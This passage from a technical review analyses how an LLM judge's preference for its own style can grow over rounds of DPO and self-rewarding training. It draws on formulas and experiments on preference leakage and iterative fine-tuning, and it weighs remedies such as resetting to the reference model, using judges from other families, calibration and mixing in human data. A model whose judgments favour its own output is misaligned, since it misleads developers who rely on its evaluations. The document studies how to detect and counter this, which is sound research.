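2. The labels carry the bias. This requires pairs in which one response has more of the favoured style than the other. The two must also be fairly close in quality, because a small bias rarely overturns a clear difference. If the better response leads by 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, a bias of 0.4 against it lowers its chance of winning only from 95 to 93 per cent. If the responses are equally good, the same bias turns an even split into 60 and 40 per cent.
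3. DPO makes the style more common in the policy's new answers. Training on particular texts has to generalise to the style they share. Human-labelled pairs that penalise the same style would work against this.
4. The new model supplies the next responses or verdicts. If it only writes the responses while an outside judge keeps the same taste, the style can spread but the judge's bias can't grow. For self-preference itself to grow, the new model must also act as judge, and its taste must shift along with its writing. Training once on a fixed dataset breaks this step.

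### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose a policy uses two equally good styles, each half the time, and the judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of picking the first. This is slightly less than the 0.44 calculated earlier for the judge that picked its own answers 70 per cent of the time. When a pair contains one response in each style, the judge picks the first style about 60 per cent of the time, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60.

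Let $b$ be the bias and $p_t$ the first style's share of the policy's answers after $t$ rounds. If every round reaches the DPO optimum and the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round, then

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{t\,b}{\beta}$$

The first round reproduces the judge's 60:40 split when beta is 1. Lowering beta to 0.1 multiplies the bias's effect on the log-odds by ten, which raises the favoured style's share to 98 per cent.

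| Training on the judge's choices | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 1, reference reset each round | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| DPO, beta 1, original reference kept | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| DPO, beta 0.1, reference reset each round | 98% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| SFT on the winner of each pair | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Keeping the original reference model stops the accumulation, because the loss always measures the implicit reward from the same starting point. SFT changes the policy more slowly because, at first, half the pairs contain two responses in the same style, and choosing between those favours neither style.

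The table's figures are for a judge whose bias stays constant. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a judge that changes with the policy, where the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. At the optimum, each round raises every response's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With a beta of 1 and one typical answer in each of two styles, a style that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69, 84 and 96 per cent over three rounds. A style that starts at 50 per cent stays there. Such a judge favours whatever the policy already writes most often, so the loop helps where the common answers are good but otherwise entrenches mistakes.

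An epoch or two of training usually stops well short of these optima. To reach 98 per cent with a beta of 0.1, the log-ratios of the two styles must move apart by 4, compared with 0.4 for a beta of 1. The net gradient towards the favoured style is also weak. That style is preferred in 60 per cent of the mixed pairs and rejected in 40 per cent, so most of their gradients cancel, leaving a fifth of the total at the start and less as the margin grows. The network can also lower the loss by learning details of individual responses without changing its general style.

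Mixed pairs also become rarer. If the policy writes both responses, half the pairs mix the two styles when the split is 50:50, but only 35 per cent do at 77:23 and 4 per cent at 98:2. This slows the loop, but it also leaves few pairs that a fairer judge could later use to reverse the change.

### Self-rewarding training

An experiment on this loop has to distinguish growing self-preference from a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which can happen without its judgments becoming more biased, and from real improvement in those answers. To measure growth in self-preference, researchers would have the model from each round compare its own answers with equally good answers from other sources. No published experiment appears to do this over successive rounds of DPO.

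Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the loop, self-rewarding language models, in 2024. One model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The new model then repeats the process.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CREAM* on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples from OpenAssistant, then ran two rounds of DPO with five responses per prompt. Models of this size give unreliable scores when prompted to act as judges, so the researchers ranked responses by implicit reward instead. A response therefore ranked highly if training had already made it more probable, so the method comes close to building in the first step of the loop.

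They also tried an external reward model and their own method, CREAM, which adjusts the self-generated labels. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Source of labels | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Model itself | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3 | Model itself, with CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3 | External reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
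| Llama 2 | Model itself | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2 | Model itself, with CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2 | External reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Llama 2 lost nine points by training on its own labels, but self-preference may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues checked whether successive Llama 3 models ranked the same responses in the same order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged −0.22 after the first round and −0.08 after the second. A model with a strong preference for one style should rank responses more consistently than that, so noisy labels are a more likely cause. However, these figures are for Llama 3, whose accuracy hardly changed, so the reason for Llama 2's decline remains uncertain.

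CREAM gives the labels less weight when successive models rank responses differently. It converts the average tau into a consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$, then trains on every pair in both directions, with weight $C$ on the model's own ranking and $1-C$ on the reverse. At a rate of 0.73, the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Without the reversed copy, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. The weighting limits the damage from noise but would not remove a stable bias, because a judge that always favoured its own style would rank responses consistently and CREAM would give its labels a high weight.

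The external reward model helped Llama 2 far more, but its labels also used the known answers to the training questions, so the gain can't be attributed to changing the judge alone.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identifies another limit on the loop. Over successive rounds, the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected responses become more alike, their gradients nearly cancel, and training stalls. The paper's method restores the contrast by using past and future versions of the model for the two responses. This may allow further improvement, but it also removes a limit on how far any bias can grow.

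*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that self-rewarding training amplifies self-preference, citing work that appears to be *Pride and Prejudice* (2024). The experiments in that paper are narrower than the survey's claim. Models including GPT-4 and Gemini revised their own answers over ten rounds, with no DPO update between revisions, and their estimates of the improvement rose faster than the quality measured against reference answers. A similar effect in DPO is plausible, but these experiments don't measure it.

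### Repeated training on selected output

Theory explains why models can improve while losing variety. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that generates several samples, from which a user picks one. The next model learns to imitate the picks. When the user chooses from a very large number of samples each time, $t$ rounds give the same result as RLHF with a beta of $1/t$. Three rounds are therefore equivalent to a beta of one third, which gives 77 per cent in the two-style example, the same as three rounds of DPO with a beta of 1.

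Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average reward, measured on an exponential scale, rises faster when rewards vary more, and that this variation eventually disappears, leaving only the highest-scoring kinds of answer. If the reward measures quality, the model improves as it loses variety, but any extra reward for the model's own style makes that style spread in the same way.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards the model's average output instead of staying fixed. Training only on selected output then has many possible end points. A kind of answer takes over completely if it has a large enough early lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. The judges here are people, so this isn't self-preference, but a model whose judgments followed its own writing could produce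 the same dynamics.

The closest DPO experiment is by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In later rounds of DPO, every chosen response came from the latest model and every rejected response came from the original one. When each round continued from the previous model, the traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

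When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. It persisted only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per round, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round. Repeated supervised training usually left traits unchanged or weakened them.

Suppose the latest model's log-odds of showing a trait exceed the original model's by $d$, and the models don't otherwise differ. By the DPO formula for independently drawn responses, the next model's log-odds at the optimum exceed the original's by $d(1+1/\beta)$ if training continues from the latest model, and by $d/\beta$ if it restarts from the original. With a beta of 0.1, a value used in some runs, even a restarted model should end up with ten times the difference. This mostly didn't happen, which shows that training can stop far short of the optimum.

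Roe and colleagues built the preference for recent output into the labels and measured traits rather than judgments. Their experiment supports the third and fourth steps of the loop but assumes the first two.

### Preference leakage

Labels and training text can also pass one model's preferences to another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a judge's bias towards a student model trained on data from the judge or a related model. They trained one student on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models compare the students.

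The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 61.8 per cent and Gemini gives the same student 38.2 per cent, the average is 50 per cent. GPT-4o's rate is 11.8 points higher, so the score is 23.6 per cent. The scores for both students are then averaged. The table shows results for Mistral 7B students.

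| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's SFT data | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge wrote the SFT data | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote the SFT data | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote the SFT data | 2.8% |
| Judge labelled the student's DPO pairs | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers served as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

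The DPO result is the most direct evidence on the middle of the loop. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then used the judge only to supply the labels. The student seems to have picked up some of the judge's preferences from those labels, but its score of 5.2 per cent corresponds to win rates of only about 52.6 and 47.4 per cent. The result of −2.7 per cent without training suggests that scores this small could be noise. The experiment also does not show that DPO is less prone to leakage than SFT, because the SFT students learnt from the judge's full answers and the DPO students only from its labels.

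The second row covers two generations of training. The earlier student passed on the judge's preferences nearly as strongly as the judge did, so the preferences persisted through another round of training but did not grow stronger.

Leakage also depends on which judges are compared. Scores were 16 to 28 per cent for pairs of judges that included Gemini, but close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A developer who uses related models to supply training data and evaluate the result could mistake leakage for improvement.

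### Self-training without a judge

In G-Zero, the chosen answer is always the one the model wrote with a hint, so no judge's bias can affect the labels. A source cue still can. If hints make answers more structured, DPO will reward structure whether or not the hinted answer is better. Huang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore depends on few of the labels being wrong. They keep only the half of the pairs in which the hint changed the model's predictions least, and drop any pair whose chosen answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one.

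After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3 8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama 3.1 8B. At least some of this improvement is real, because six of the seven scores come from mathematics problems with known answers or instructions that a program can check. A larger Qwen model judged the chat answers, and its scores show no sign of a growing preference for its own family, since Qwen3's score fell from 8.94 to 8.47 while Llama's rose from 24.12 to 27.86. None of these scores measures how the trained models would judge their own answers.

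Self-generated pairs also produced the safest models in the comparison of seven ways to build safety data, so training a model on its own text is not harmful in itself.

### What fDPO could do to human-written text

The reward model's bias can't grow under fDPO, because fDPO never trains on the policy's new samples and keeps the same reward model throughout. But deleting examples can still shift the dataset towards the model's style.

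Suppose human-written responses and the policy's samples are equally good, and the reward model's scores for each have a standard deviation of 1, but it scores human text one point lower. A human-written chosen response then outscores a new sample from the policy 24 per cent of the time instead of 50. Suppose also that a dataset has 100 pairs in which a human response beat a model's and 100 in which it lost, and that filtering keeps only pairs whose chosen response outscores a new sample. One round leaves about 24 pairs of the first kind and 50 of the second. Without any label changing, the share of pairs in which the model's response is the chosen one rises from 50 to 68 per cent.

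Deleting pairs in which both responses are human-written has a less direct effect, because the policy loses only examples of how good human writing differs from bad.

The bias could increase during training. As the policy learns to match the reward model's preferences, its samples score higher and more human-written responses fall below the threshold. The published results aren't enough to tell whether this happened. Morimura and colleagues suggest that future versions might use DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. That would simplify the method, but the policy would then help select its own training data, and its learned preferences could feed back into the filter.

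### Remedies and the evidence for them

Restarting each round from the original model has the best experimental support, which comes from Roe and colleagues' DPO runs. However, the restarted model loses earlier improvements unless it relearns them from the new data.

Judges from another model family should also help. In the leakage experiments, the score fell from 23.6 to 8.9 and then 2.8 per cent as the judge became less closely related to the model that generated the data. But an unrelated judge has its own biases, and many judges may favour model-written text over human writing. Using judges from several families would reduce only the biases they don't share.

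Hiding authorship does little, because a judge can favour a style without recognising where it came from. The judges in Li and colleagues' experiments identified their own students' answers no better than chance, while a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82 per cent of the time. Rewriting the answers before judging targets the style itself, and when a Qwen model removed their stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. But in a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing slightly raised a measure of GPT-4's bias towards its students, from 17.8 to 18.7.

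Calibration, which estimates the judge's bias on a held-out set and corrects for it, worked better in that test, lowering the measure to 7.3. Human labels on a sample could serve the same purpose in preference data. With 400 human verdicts on pairs that mix two styles, the estimated log-odds of people's preference has a margin of error of about 0.2. A smaller beta requires a more accurate correction. If a bias of 0.2 remains, the DPO optimum turns an even split into 55:45 with a beta of 1, but into 88:12 with a beta of 0.1. There is no evidence from DPO training for either calibration or Yang and colleagues' method of judging each aspect of quality separately.

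The argument for including a fixed share of human text comes mainly from theory about imitation. Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding real data in every round limits how far the model can drift. In the two-style example, suppose the model learns from picks among a very large number of samples, mixed with human text in which both styles are equally common. Without human text, the favoured style would approach 100 per cent. It eventually settles at 86 per cent if a tenth of the data is human-written, 76 per cent if a fifth is, and 59 per cent if half is.

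When the judge's preferences also drift, Wei and colleagues show that there is a single stable outcome if the share of reference data is large enough. Their bound on how much selection can magnify a difference between two models is always at least six, so a guarantee based on it requires reference data to make up more than five sixths of the total, though a much smaller share may be enough in practice. In supervised training, Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of synthetic text mixed with human writing, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

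In DPO, human-written text can counter the judge's bias only if some preference pairs compare it with model-generated text and people choose the better response in those pairs.
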